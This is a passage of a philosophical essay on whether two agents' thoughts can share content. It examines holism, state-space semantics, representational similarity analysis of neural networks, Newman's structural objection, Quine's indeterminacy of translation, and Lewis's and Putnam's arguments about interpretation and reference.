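Suppose we somehow had the pairing. Ada believes that red boxes usually hold triangles and Ben doesn't. On learning that box 2 is red, Ada becomes 90% confident that it holds a triangle, while Ben stays at 25%. Their thoughts then differ in role, even though the two agents seem to disagree only about boxes. Fodor and Ernie Lepore turned this kind of difference into a general objection in their 1992 book on holism, the doctrine that the meaning of each representation depends on its connections with all the others. In outline, the argument goes:

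1. The content of a thought depends on its inferential connections with other thoughts.
2. There is no principled way to count some of these connections and leave out the rest, so they all count.
3. Any two agents have some different beliefs, and therefore make some different inferences.
4. The difference spreads, because each thought is connected to others whose content depends on further connections.
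5. So no thought of one agent has the same content as any thought of the other.

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, illustrate the problem with two people. Joan believes that mushrooms grow from spores, and John believes that they grow from seeds. If the argument's conclusion is true, John has no thoughts with the same content as Joan's thoughts about mushrooms, so it is hard to see how they can disagree, even though we would like to say that Joan is right and John is wrong. The same problem arises when one person changes beliefs. If John reads a book and comes to believe that mushrooms grow from spores, the conclusion also implies that he would not have changed his mind about a question he used to get wrong, because he could no longer have his earlier thought.

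Fodor holds that any theory of concepts has to explain their publicity, that is, how more than one person can have the same concept. Much of the support for this requirement comes from communication and memory. We ordinarily suppose that when John believes what Joan tells him, he comes to believe what she believes, and that when she remembers it a year later, she still believes the same thing. Onofri points out that a holistic criterion handles Frege's cases very well, because the astronomer's two thoughts about Venus have different connections. It fails on publicity for the same reason. Some philosophers accept holism anyway. *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* identifies the meaning of an expression with its role in the complete system of expressions, as an account of how an agent understands language from the inside. That may be defensible for one agent, but it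 gives no way to say that Ada and Ben agree.

Even if every connection affects content, the argument does not show that any difference in connections changes it. A class's average mark depends on every pupil's mark, yet two classes with different marks can have the same average. Content might likewise depend on all of an agent's beliefs and still be the same for two agents whose beliefs differ somewhat. But a defender who relies on this possibility has to say how the connections determine content, and Block admits that conceptual role theorists have no agreed account of that.

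Fodor argued in 1998 that we can't escape the requirement of identity by saying that Joan's and John's concepts need only be similar. As Goldstone and Rogosky report the argument, he considers two people's concepts of George Washington, which are presumably similar to the extent that the two people have the same beliefs about him. If they literally share a belief, such as that he was president, then some contents are identical after all, and the theory hasn't explained how. If their beliefs are only similar, then the theory has explained similarity of content by appealing to similarity of content. Measuring similarity by common features leads to the same dilemma, since we have to know which features are the same before we can count them.

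### Counting only some inferences

One reply is to reject the second step and hold that only some inferences fix content. This works best for logical words. To mean "and" by a word, an agent plausibly needs only to infer "p and q" from p together with q, and to infer each of p and q from "p and q". If inferences about where mushrooms come from don't help fix the concept of a mushroom, Joan and John share the concept and disagree about a fact.

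The reply also answers another objection from Fodor and Lepore. Someone may infer "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake" without being disposed to infer it from "this is rattling" or from "this is a snake". The role of the whole phrase then doesn't follow from the roles of its parts, although the meaning of a phrase is supposed to follow from the meanings of its parts. If the inference to danger isn't part of the phrase's meaning, the example doesn't conflict with this principle.

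This view lacks a principle for choosing which inferences must match. Block compares two agents who differ over whether to infer "dangerous" from "tiger" with two who differ over whether to infer "animal". Most people feel that the difference over "animal" is more serious. The traditional explanation is that "tigers are animals" is analytic, or true by virtue of meaning alone, but W. V. Quine seriously challenged the idea that there is a scientifically respectable line between such truths and the rest. Even with such a line, the analytic inferences may be too few to tell concepts apart. Block observes that if we leave out inferences like "can probably purr", those that remain for "cat" are the same as those for "dog".

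Block mentions a version due to Paul Horwich that tries to do without analytic truths. In this version, a symbol's content is fixed by the basic regularities that explain the rest of an agent's use of it. This seems the most promising version for agents whose workings we can examine. But it probably gives K7 and M2 different contents, because Ada uses K7 as she does because she counts sides, and Ben uses M2 as he does because he counts corners. If instead both "has three sides" and "has three corners" fixed the content of any concept of triangles, K7 and M2 would match as soon as both agents had learned both inferences. Whether Ada and Ben share a proposition therefore depends on which inferences we count, and we would need an independent reason for choosing them.

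### Settling for similarity

Block himself leans towards replacing the question "same or different?" with degrees of similarity along many dimensions. He compares this to the way decision theorists replaced "believes or doesn't believe" with degrees of belief, which got rid of several paradoxes. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that similar contents can't serve the purposes for which we need contents.

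One of their examples concerns truth. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a theory that allowed "is dead" to stand for anything similar to being dead would get the truth conditions wrong. Another concerns action. Imitation diamonds are very similar to diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation. If we explain what people do by combining a desire for something with a belief about how to get it, the belief has to be about getting that same thing.

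These examples are weaker objections to Block than they seem. His theory treats reference and truth conditions as a separate factor, so they can match exactly even when the roles match only to a degree. Explaining Ada's actions also doesn't require her contents to resemble Ben's, because the explanation doesn't combine her desires with his beliefs. Her desire for a K7 combines with her own belief about where K7s are because the same label occurs in both.

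Exact truth conditions also offer a way to answer Fodor's question about George Washington. Two people literally share a belief if their beliefs are true in the same situations, so we can measure the similarity of their concepts without circularity by counting the beliefs they share. But all truths of geometry would then count as a single belief again, a problem that matching roles in reasoning was supposed to solve.

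Another problem is how to weigh the differences. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people whose concepts of Nebraska are alike, except that one thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The idea of similarity doesn't determine how much less similar this makes their concepts, and any number we choose reflects a decision about which beliefs matter.

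If Ada's thought expresses the same proposition as Ben's, and Ben's the same as Carl's, then Ada's expresses the same proposition as Carl's. Similarity also fails to meet this condition, because small differences can add up until Ada's thought is no longer similar to Carl's. Someone who thinks similarity of degree is enough can accept this, but then has to say that strictly speaking no two agents express the same proposition, and explain agreement and disagreement in some other way. For example, if John's thought is 80% similar to the one Joan rejects, it is unclear whether she has contradicted him.

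### Correspondence

Goldstone and Rogosky propose replacing Fodor's publicity with a weaker requirement. Joan's concept corresponds to John's if the two play equivalent roles within their own systems, even if their contents are not exactly the same. Joan's concept of mushrooms can then correspond to John's despite the disagreement about spores, and we can say that John's is less informed.

Correspondence also differs from similarity. John's concept of an alligator may be very similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because John's concept of a crocodile matches hers better. Correspondence depends on which concept fits best, so there is no need to decide how similar two concepts must be to count as the same. For Ada and Ben, K7 would correspond to M2 if K7 relates to Ada's labels for squares and pentagons much as M2 relates to Ben's.

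Goldstone and Rogosky's method seems to avoid Fodor's circle because it describes each system only by how similar its concepts are to one another, without any list of shared beliefs or features. We can compare Joan's rating of how similar mushrooms are to moss with John's ratings without first knowing which of his concepts is about moss, and look for the pairing of concepts that makes the two sets of ratings fit best. Their simulations suggest that we can often recover such a pairing. So Fodor was wrong if he meant that nobody could match concepts across people without first identifying some shared contents.

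But a match of this kind doesn't establish that two thoughts express the same proposition, and Goldstone and Rogosky don't claim that it does. They note that their method can pair Joan's concept of a mushroom with John's without revealing what either is a concept of. A concept's best match also depends on the other concepts in each system. Suppose Joan knows about crocodiles but not alligators, and John knows about alligators but not crocodiles. Her crocodile concept and his alligator concept may well be each other's best match. If John then learns about crocodiles, his alligator concept will probably stop being the best match for hers, although it applies to the same animals as before. Even while the two concepts match, Joan's thought that there is a crocodile in the river can be true when John's corresponding thought is false.

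## The view that content is a position in a structure

In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland identified a concept's content with its position among the agent's other concepts, a stronger claim than Goldstone and Rogosky would later make. His model was the artificial neural network, where a layer's activity is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Each face given to a trained network produces a point, and similar faces tend to produce points that are close together. For Churchland, a concept is a point or region in such a space, and its content lies in its distances from the other concepts. On this view K7 has its content because it is close to Ada's label for squares, far from her label for octagons, and so on.

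Fodor and Lepore named this view state-space semantics. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) think that it explains why different people largely agree about which things are similar, why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, and why they find some members of a category more typical than others. Many neuroscientists describe the brain this way. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) treat each neuron in a brain region as a dimension and each object a person sees as a point, and hold that the geometry of the points "defines the nature of the representation". The view also suits private labels, because the distance between two labels doesn't depend on how either looks to an outsider.

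### What do the dimensions mean?

In Churchland's example of a space for faces, each dimension corresponds to a property such as the width of the nose. He drew three dimensions for simplicity but thought people probably use at least twenty. Two people's concepts of a face are similar if they have similar positions in the space. Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that this compares positions in one space, while two people have two spaces. They argued that we can't say the two spaces are the same until we know that their dimensions are the same, and since these are dimensions of meaning, this is "just the old semantic identity problem back again".

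*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* illustrates the objection with two people's concepts of a dog. One person places dogs low on size and in the middle on speed. The other places them low on usefulness and in the middle on furriness. Dogs have the same coordinates in both cases, but the two people clearly don't think of dogs in the same way.

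We also need to explain how a dimension gets its content. It can't come from the dimension's position in some further space, because that space would have dimensions whose content also needed explaining. According to Fodor and Lepore, Churchland came to accept that causal relations to the world fix what the dimensions stand for. They then ask why causal relations shouldn't fix all other content too. If a dimension stands for redness because of its connection with red things, a concept could stand for dogs because of its connection with dogs, and we wouldn't need its position in the space to explain its content. This seems to me the more serious of the two objections, since it would remain even if everyone's dimensions were the same.

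### Laakso and Cottrell's answer

Laakso and Cottrell answer the objection about comparing spaces by comparing distances instead of dimensions. They accept that a concept's relations to other concepts determine its content, and propose that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own spaces. We can measure these distances without knowing what any dimension means, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

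Their method starts by showing the same m stimuli to two networks and recording the activity each stimulus produces. For each network, they compute the distance between every pair of activity patterns, which gives a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances, and they correlate the two lists. A correlation of 1 means one list is a scaled and shifted copy of the other, and 0 means there is no linear relation between them. Moving, rotating or reflecting a network's whole space changes none of its distances, and doubling all of them doesn't change the correlation.

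The networks' task was to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, so each network yielded 196,251 distances. Laakso and Cottrell gave different networks different encodings of the samples, which they compare to the sense organs of different species:

- The "real" encoding gave the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths, as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding wrote each intensity as eight zeros and ones, which made 96 inputs.
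- The "gaussian" encoding turned each intensity into a bump of activity spread over five units.
- The "sequential" encoding ignored the light and gave only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit. The list was in order of colour, so the number carried some information about the answer.

They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units (the units between input and output). The correlations between hidden-layer distances were all above 0.87 among networks with the same encoding, and all above 0.8 between networks with the real, binary and gaussian encodings. Correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

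A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Those with three or more agreed closely with others that had the same encoding, with an average correlation of 0.934 for both the real and the sequential encodings. Distances between the real inputs had an average correlation of only 0.232 with distances in the hidden layers, so the hidden layers weren't just copying their inputs.

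This is good evidence that the number of units doesn't matter much. The evidence about different "sense organs" is weaker, because three of the encodings rewrite the same 12 intensities and the distances between their inputs were already correlated (nearly 1 for real and gaussian, about 0.6 for binary with either). The sequential encoding is the better test, and in the second experiment the correlation between real and sequential networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training is the most likely reason. Even so, the result suggests that networks can learn to give the same five answers while representing the samples in quite different arrangements. If content is position, such networks have different concepts of red even when they apply them to the same samples.

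Churchland had welcomed the method as a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that he was confusing neural space, whose dimensions are neurons, with semantic space, whose dimensions are properties. The method may show that creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but it doesn't follow that those states have similar contents. That is correct, and the experiments can't show that the contents are similar, because Laakso and Cottrell take from Churchland the premise that distances between activity patterns capture content. They show only that someone who accepts this premise can compare two agents.

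Another of Fodor and Lepore's arguments has less force against the method. They imagine someone who represents things on only three dimensions, hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light, and someone else who also has a dimension for how animate things are. The second person thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The two people place rocks identically on the three shared dimensions, but their concepts of a rock hardly seem similar. This is a problem for Churchland's suggestion that we compare the spaces by finding the smaller one inside the larger, but not for a comparison of distances. Suppose rocks and turtles are 3 units apart on the shared dimensions and 4 units apart in animacy. The distance between them is then 3 for the first person and √(3² + 4²) = 5 for the second, so the method detects the difference as long as turtles are among the things compared.

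### Isomorphism and automorphism

If content is position, two agents have exactly the same contents only when their structures match exactly. Let Ada have the labels K7 for triangles, K1 for squares and K4 for octagons, and let the distance between two labels be the difference in the number of sides:

| | K7 (triangle) | K1 (square) | K4 (octagon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K7 (triangle) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
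| K1 (square) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| K4 (octagon) | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Ben has M2, M6 and M9 for the same shapes, and his distances are differences in the number of corners, so his table contains the same numbers. An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping between two systems that preserves the chosen relations in both directions. Here it is a pairing f of Ada's labels with Ben's such that

d_Ben(f(x), f(y)) = d_Ada(x, y) for every pair x, y.

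Three labels can be paired with three others in six ways, but only one pairing is an isomorphism. K7 and K1 are 1 apart, and the only M labels 1 apart are M2 and M6, so K7 and K1 must go to those two in some order, which leaves M9 for K4. Since K7 is 5 from K4 and only M2 is 5 from M9, K7 goes to M2 and K1 goes to M6.

If we replace the octagons with pentagons, which Ada labels K5 and Ben labels M3, triangles and pentagons are each 1 away from squares and 2 away from each other. Swapping K7 and K5 while leaving K1 in place therefore preserves every distance. This swap is an automorphism, an isomorphism from a system to itself. Leaving everything in place is always an automorphism, but if another automorphism exists, the system has more than one equally good match with any other system with the same structure. Here K7 can match either M2, Ben's label for triangles, or M3, his label for pentagons,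 and both matches preserve the distances.

This is awkward for the view even in Ada's case alone. K7 and K5 have the same position in her system, so if content were nothing but position, her thought that box 2 holds a triangle would have the same content as her thought that it holds a pentagon. A defender could say that real systems are rich enough to have no such symmetries, but then the two thoughts differ in content only by luck.

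Laakso and Cottrell avoid the problem by assuming that we know which stimulus produced each point. They pair the point for sample 12 in one network with the point for sample 12 in the other before comparing any distances. This is sensible, but it means the pairing comes from what caused the states, not from their positions. Whether distances could reveal the pairing without shared stimuli is a separate question.

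### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists now use a descendant of this method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), to compare people with monkeys, one brain region with another, and brains with artificial networks. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Researchers show the same stimuli to two systems. For each system, they tabulate the distance between its responses to every pair of stimuli. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables.

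Two structures can score highly without being isomorphic. If Ada's three distances are 1, 4 and 5 and Ben's are 2, 3 and 9, no pairing preserves them. But the distances come in the same order, so a rank correlation gives a perfect 1, while an ordinary correlation gives about 0.78. Researchers have to choose between such measures, and between several ways of measuring distance. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing distances pair by pair can't capture the shape of a space at all. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* criticizes the literature for having many competing measures but no settled answer to what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

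Dujmović and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that two systems can get a high score while responding to entirely different features of the stimuli. Their simplest example uses two clusters of points on a plane. The similarity of two responses depends on the distance between the points in one system, and on the angle between them as seen from the origin in the other. With clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), the centres are about 9.9 apart and the angle is about 76 degrees, so both systems separate the clusters and their similarity tables are highly correlated. With centres at (1, 1) and (8, 8), the distance is again about 9.9 but the angle is zero, so only the first system separates the clusters and the correlation is low.

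Dujmović and colleagues then showed the same thing in large networks. They trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They trained others on copies of the photographs with a single added pixel whose location indicated the category. These networks sorted pictures with the pixel perfectly but did little better than chance without it, so they had learned where the pixel was rather than what dogs look like. In one version, the researchers chose the locations so that categories that were close together in the ordinary network had pixels that were close together in the picture. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between this network and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the locations did not follow the ordinary network's distances, and it was low in every version when the pixel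 was missing.

Comparisons with brains gave similar results. Dujmović and colleagues used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. They trained networks to rely on a small patch in each image, placed so that the distances between patches followed the distances between the monkeys' responses. These networks matched the monkeys as well as networks trained on natural images did. For a comparison with human brains, they placed the pixels without consulting the brain data. They put the pixels for animate things nearer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces nearer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks trained this way scored as well as an ordinary network, while those trained with random pixel locations scored significantly worse.

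The last result matters most, because real pictures have the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs resemble each other more than either resembles a ship, in shape, colour and texture. A system that uses only texture could therefore get a high score with one that uses only shape, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that they share a mechanism. Dujmović and colleagues call such mistakes probable, but say they don't know whether such features explain the scores in published studies. Their experiments show that a high score is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, but they don't show that any particular published conclusion is false.

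I don't find it believable that the pixel network and the ordinary one represent the same things, though someone who thinks content is position could accept it. The pixel network's state for dogs doesn't track dogs once the pixel is gone, so it is hardly true in the same situations as the ordinary network's state. A better reply is that the positions were never the same, because pictures without the pixel are also stimuli, and a table of distances that included them would show the difference. But then content depends on distances across all possible stimuli, and a score computed from any actual set may change when we add more.

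This affects K7 and M2. If the stimuli are all closed figures, Ada's and Ben's tables are identical. If we add open zigzags, which only Ben's counter responds to, the tables may differ. So whether the two labels have the same position depends on whether the comparison should include open figures, and the view that content is position doesn't determine that.

### Newman's objection

An older objection applies to any view that relies on structure alone. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we learn from physics only the structure of the external world, not what the things in it are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), that if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know almost nothing, because any large enough collection of things has that structure under some relation.

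The proof is short. Pair Ada's labels with Ben's in some absurd way, such as K7 with M9, K1 with M2 and K4 with M6, and call this pairing g. Then define a new "distance" on Ben's labels by copying Ada's:

d*(g(x), g(y)) = d_Ada(x, y).

So M9 and M2 are 1 apart, M2 and M6 are 4 apart, and M9 and M6 are 5 apart. The pairing now preserves every distance because we defined the distances to make it do so, and it matches Ada's label for triangles with Ben's for octagons. We could have assigned the same distances to any three objects. So if we claim only that some relation gives Ben's labels the same structure as Ada's, we are claiming only that he has as many labels as she does.

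In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis defends Russell and argues that the charge of triviality doesn't show that claims about structure are uninformative. Comparisons between agents have a more direct defence. Laakso and Cottrell chose ordinary distance between activity patterns before they looked at the results, and nothing guaranteed that it would give a correlation of 0.934. Newman's objection doesn't make such findings trivial, but anyone who identifies content with position must still explain why ordinary distance counts and d* doesn't. Newman anticipated that a defender might distinguish real relations from fictitious ones, and argued that this would end in a much less tenable distinction between important and trivial relations.

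### Restricting the relations

One reply is that only natural relations count, meaning those that mark real similarities and differences and were not invented for the purpose. This excludes d*, which we defined by copying someone else's table. But it leaves several natural relations, including straight-line distance and angle, and Dujmović and colleagues' two clusters show that these two can disagree completely. Dujmović and colleagues also cite a comparison of many distance measures on brain data in which no measure was best in every study.

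A natural relation also need not matter to the agent. Suppose we double the activity of one hidden unit in Ada's network and halve the strength of its outgoing connections. The next layer receives the same input as before, so Ada stores the same labels and does the same things. But the distances in the hidden layer have changed, and not all by the same factor. If distance in that layer fixed content, we would have changed what Ada thinks without changing anything she could notice or do.

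A natural response is to count only relations that the system uses. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, develop an account of this kind, based on mechanisms that exploit structural similarity to prepare an agent for action. Such a mechanism must refer to a target, identify its characteristics and evaluate the information it has, for instance by checking whether two sources are consistent. The match itself is a pair of functions, one from the types in a classification A to the types in a classification B, and the other from the individual items in B back to those in A. For every item b in B and type a in A,

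f_down(b) is of type a in A if and only if b is of type f_up(a) in B.

Their example is software that reads a typed page. The marks on the page vary, but every mark that counts as an "e" should become the character "e". They also allow partial matches, in which the condition must hold for only some items and some types. That requirement is very weak by itself, so the degree of match and the demand that a mechanism exploit the match have to exclude nearly all the bad matches.

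Requiring that the system use the distance does exclude d*. If Ada decides how to treat an unfamiliar figure by finding the nearest label, ordinary distance affects what she does, and no process in Ben uses d*. This is the best of the three restrictions, but it changes the view. What a system uses depends on its inputs, its later processing and its actions, so content is no longer just a position among concepts. The restriction also doesn't remove the symmetry between triangles and pentagons. Ada's nearest-label rule uses the distances 1, 1 and 2, and swapping K7 with K5 preserves them all. The two labels are distinguished by their causes, since triangles cause one and pentagons cause the other. This again raises Fodor and Lepore's question of why such causal connections shouldn't fix the content by themselves. Mamak and Miłkowski accept that RSA alone cannot fully describe the mechanisms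 that do the representing.

A third proposal restricts the mappings themselves. In *Semantic Channel Theory* (Xu 2026), two sets of states are synonymous only if a formula in a chosen vocabulary defines a one-to-one mapping between them that preserves their order in time. The vocabulary leaves out symbols that serve only for bookkeeping, such as an arbitrary numbering of the states. Xu excludes them because they would let us match any two finite sets of the same size by pairing the first item with the first, the second with the second, and so on.

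For Ada and Ben, the result depends on the vocabulary. If it has no terms that relate her states to his, no formula can define a mapping between them, so the two sets aren't synonymous, however alike they are. If it includes "is stored for the same figures as", a formula can pair K7 with M2, but only because the matching is already built into the vocabulary. If the vocabulary can only be used to rank each agent's labels by how many sides or corners they stand for, one formula pairs the lowest label with the lowest and the highest with the highest, so K7 goes to M2. Another pairs the lowest with the highest, so K7 goes to M3, the label for pentagons. Both mappings preserve the distances 1, 1 and 2, and both meet Xu's definition if the agents stored all the labels at the same time. Xu accepts that there may be more than one such mapping, and chooses one and keeps to it.

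## The view that sameness depends on the scheme of translation

On W. V. Quine's view, we can only choose one mapping and keep to it. He held that different ways of translating one agent's labels into another's can fit all the evidence equally well, and that no further fact then makes one of them correct. He rejected what he called the myth of a museum, in which "the exhibits are meanings and the words ..." (quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies*, 2013). If the myth were true, K7 and M2 would label either one exhibit or two, and we could find out which by looking. Rejecting the myth doesn't require giving up propositions. Lewis points out in *Radical Interpretation* (1974) that there may well be exhibits, and that the mistake is to assume each label belongs to exactly one of them.

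### Gavagai

Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations. Suppose the speaker says yes whenever a rabbit is in view and no otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains why these answers aren't enough to translate the word. Whenever a rabbit is there, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, and so is a brief stage in a rabbit's life. A second linguist could translate the sentence as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", and the speaker's answers would fit that translation just as well.

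A linguist could test what "gavagai" means by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to show that the word applies to whole rabbits, but this assumes that the speaker's phrase translates as "is the same as". The phrase might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then yes is also the right answer if gavagais are rabbit parts. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the test, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard argued that a sufficiently contrived translation can always get around it.

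K7 could likewise stand for triangles or for undetached parts of triangles, since box 2 holds one if and only if it holds the other. These differ more than "three-sided" and "three-cornered" do, because a side of a triangle is part of a triangle but is not itself a triangle. Yet Ada's whole thought about box 2 has the same truth conditions either way. So the example is not a problem for the view that propositions are sets of possible situations, but it is a problem for the view that they are built out of parts.

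Quine also argued that even the truth values of whole sentences can vary between translations. Suppose two theories of the world, A and B, agree about everything observable. A linguist who believes A could still translate the speaker as holding either theory. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about tables. Quine replied that once we accept a theory of nature, it settles the facts about tables, but even the whole truth about nature would leave the choice between translations open. This reply depends on which facts count as facts about nature. Quine counted the speaker's dispositions to say yes and no. If the speaker's brain works through A's equations and never B's, that is also a fact about nature, and it seems to favour A.

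### Radical interpretation

Quine's student Donald Davidson replaced the linguist's dictionary with a theory that gives the truth conditions of every sentence in the speaker's language. The evidence for the theory is which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. For example, a German speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter makes the speaker as intelligible as possible, usually by crediting her with reasonable and mostly true beliefs.

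The principle of charity doesn't always pick out a single interpretation. If someone calls emeralds "blue", we can say that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong. Davidson thought that no fact decides between these interpretations.

Lewis allows much more evidence. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the charge of every particle in him, his history, and what causes what. The problem is to get from these facts to what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis isn't asking how anyone could find this out in practice, but how far the physical facts determine it. He proposes six constraints:

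- Karl should believe and want roughly what we would in his place, given his evidence and training. This is Lewis's version of charity.
- His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for the way his body moves.
- What his sentences mean should fit a shared practice of speaking truthfully.
- A finite and preferably simple set of rules should generate those meanings.
- The sentences he is disposed to utter should normally express what he believes.
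- His beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Most of these are about public language, so they help less with agents like Ada and Ben, who have only private labels. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from the first two constraints before turning to Karl's language.

Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. The truth conditions of whole sentences don't determine the meanings of their parts, as "gavagai" shows, and sometimes several imperfect interpretations are equally good compromises. But he denied that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still assign different beliefs. A proof of that, he wrote, would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo, and his only support for it was that nobody had produced a convincing counterexample.

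### Access to every weight

Chalmers describes a version of the problem for AI in which the interpreter starts from the computational facts. For a neural network, these include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Chalmers thinks we can know nearly all of them, so his interpreter isn't restricted to behaviour, as Davidson's is. Suppose Ada and Ben sort the same cards into the same piles, but she counts sides and he counts corners. An interpreter who can read and alter their weights can discover this difference, even though it doesn't show in how they sort the cards.

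It is less clear that this answers Quine. A complete description of Ada's network would list every cause and effect of K7, but not what K7 stands for. Suppose the network keeps one record for each figure and updates it as the figure moves. This seems to be evidence that K7 stands for whole, lasting triangles, but a follower of Quine could say that the record groups together brief stages of the same triangle. The weights are the same on either description. We can reply that the description in terms of lasting triangles explains more simply why the network has such a record. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it relies on our own standard of explanation, which is not found in the weights.

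Interpreting one agent may also require considering others of its kind. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis considers a model of calculator in which a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. In a defective calculator the state no longer functions as usual, but Lewis says it still has the same meaning, because the best scheme for calculators of that model assigns it that meaning. He thinks the same is true of people. For trained networks, it is unclear what should count as the same model. Exact copies surely do, but two networks with the same design may have learned to use corresponding units for entirely different things. Lewis allows that if people's hardware varied that much, Karl, the person being interpreted, might be the only actual member of his kind.

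### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam's argument doesn't depend on the peculiarities of rabbits. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* summarises its simplest form as a reshuffling of the world's objects, after which "cat" might apply to cherries. A world of two objects is enough to show how it works. Box 2 holds a triangle and box 3 holds a square. Ada has the names X2 and X3 for the boxes. To keep the example small, let K7 apply to a box that holds a triangle and K1 to a box that holds a square. The swapped scheme exchanges the boxes throughout:

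| | Ordinary scheme | Swapped scheme |
|---|---|---|
| X2 refers to | box 2 | box 3 |
| X3 refers to | box 3 | box 2 |
| K7 applies to | box 2 | box 3 |
| K1 applies to | box 3 | box 2 |

On the ordinary scheme, "X2 is K7" is true because X2 refers to box 2 and K7 applies to box 2. On the swapped scheme it is true because X2 refers to box 3 and K7 applies to box 3. "X3 is K1" is also true on both schemes, while "X2 is K1" and "X3 is K7" are false on both. In general, if π is any one-to-one reshuffling of the objects, F is the set of things a predicate applies to, and π(F) is what F becomes after the reshuffling, then

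x is in F if and only if π(x) is in π(F).

So every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and therefore so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and" and "or". "Something is K7" keeps its truth value too, because the reshuffling doesn't add or remove any objects.

We can reinterpret K7 so that changing what is in the boxes does not expose the swap. On the swapped scheme, X2 refers to box 3. Let K7 apply, in every situation, to a box exactly when the other one holds a triangle. "X2 is K7" is then true exactly when box 2 holds a triangle, so its truth conditions match the original scheme's in every possible situation. If someone replaces the triangle in box 2 with a hexagon, the sentence becomes false on both schemes, even though nothing in box 3 has changed. Davidson's example has the same form. "Rome" could refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, as long as "is a city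 in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities.

Suppose we interpret Ada by the ordinary scheme and Ben by the swapped one. Their thoughts about box 2 are true in the same situations, so they express the same proposition if propositions are sets of situations. But if propositions have parts, as Russell thought, the two thoughts express different propositions, because Ada's is ⟨box 2, holding a triangle⟩ and Ben's is ⟨box 3, being the other box from one that holds a triangle⟩.

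Putnam also argued, more drastically, that changing what names refer to can make mistaken beliefs true. Suppose Ada has mixed up the boxes and believes "X2 is K1" and "X3 is K7". If we swap what "X2" and "X3" refer to but leave K7 and K1 alone, both beliefs come out true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives the general result that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, provided that the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things. He says Newman's objection to Russell anticipated this result. If we used a crude form of charity that only maximised true beliefs, we would therefore hardly ever find a consistent agent mistaken. Lewis finds this incredible, and concludes that something besides the truth of our theories must constrain reference.

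The permutation argument may not work within Davidson's own approach. Jackman notes in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle* that for Davidson a theory of truth is only one part of a larger theory of behaviour, so we can't assume that a reshuffled theory fits all the evidence equally well.

### Three replies to the argument

One reply is that box 2 caused Ada to store X2, since her camera was pointing at it, so X2 refers to box 2 and the swapped scheme is wrong. Putnam answers that this is just more theory, because we can reinterpret the word "cause" like any other. Lewis, following Michael Devitt, replies that reference must follow the actual causes, and that it isn't enough for our sentences about causes to come out true on some interpretation. This seems right, because light travels from box 2 to the camera whatever anyone means by "cause", and an engineer can check by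 covering the box. Causes can therefore rule out the swap, but they don't settle Quine's original problem, because the triangle, its visible surface and its present stage are all involved in causing K7.

Lewis prefers to appeal to natural properties, much as defenders of structure appeal to natural relations. A standard example of an unnatural property is Nelson Goodman's "grue", which on one version applies to green things up to a certain date and to blue things afterwards. Before that date, nothing in our use of "green" shows that we don't mean grue. Lewis answers that, other things being equal, the better interpretation assigns more natural properties. A property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects it to the basic properties of physics. "Holding a triangle" is therefore more natural than "being the other box from one that holds a triangle", whose definition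 contains it.

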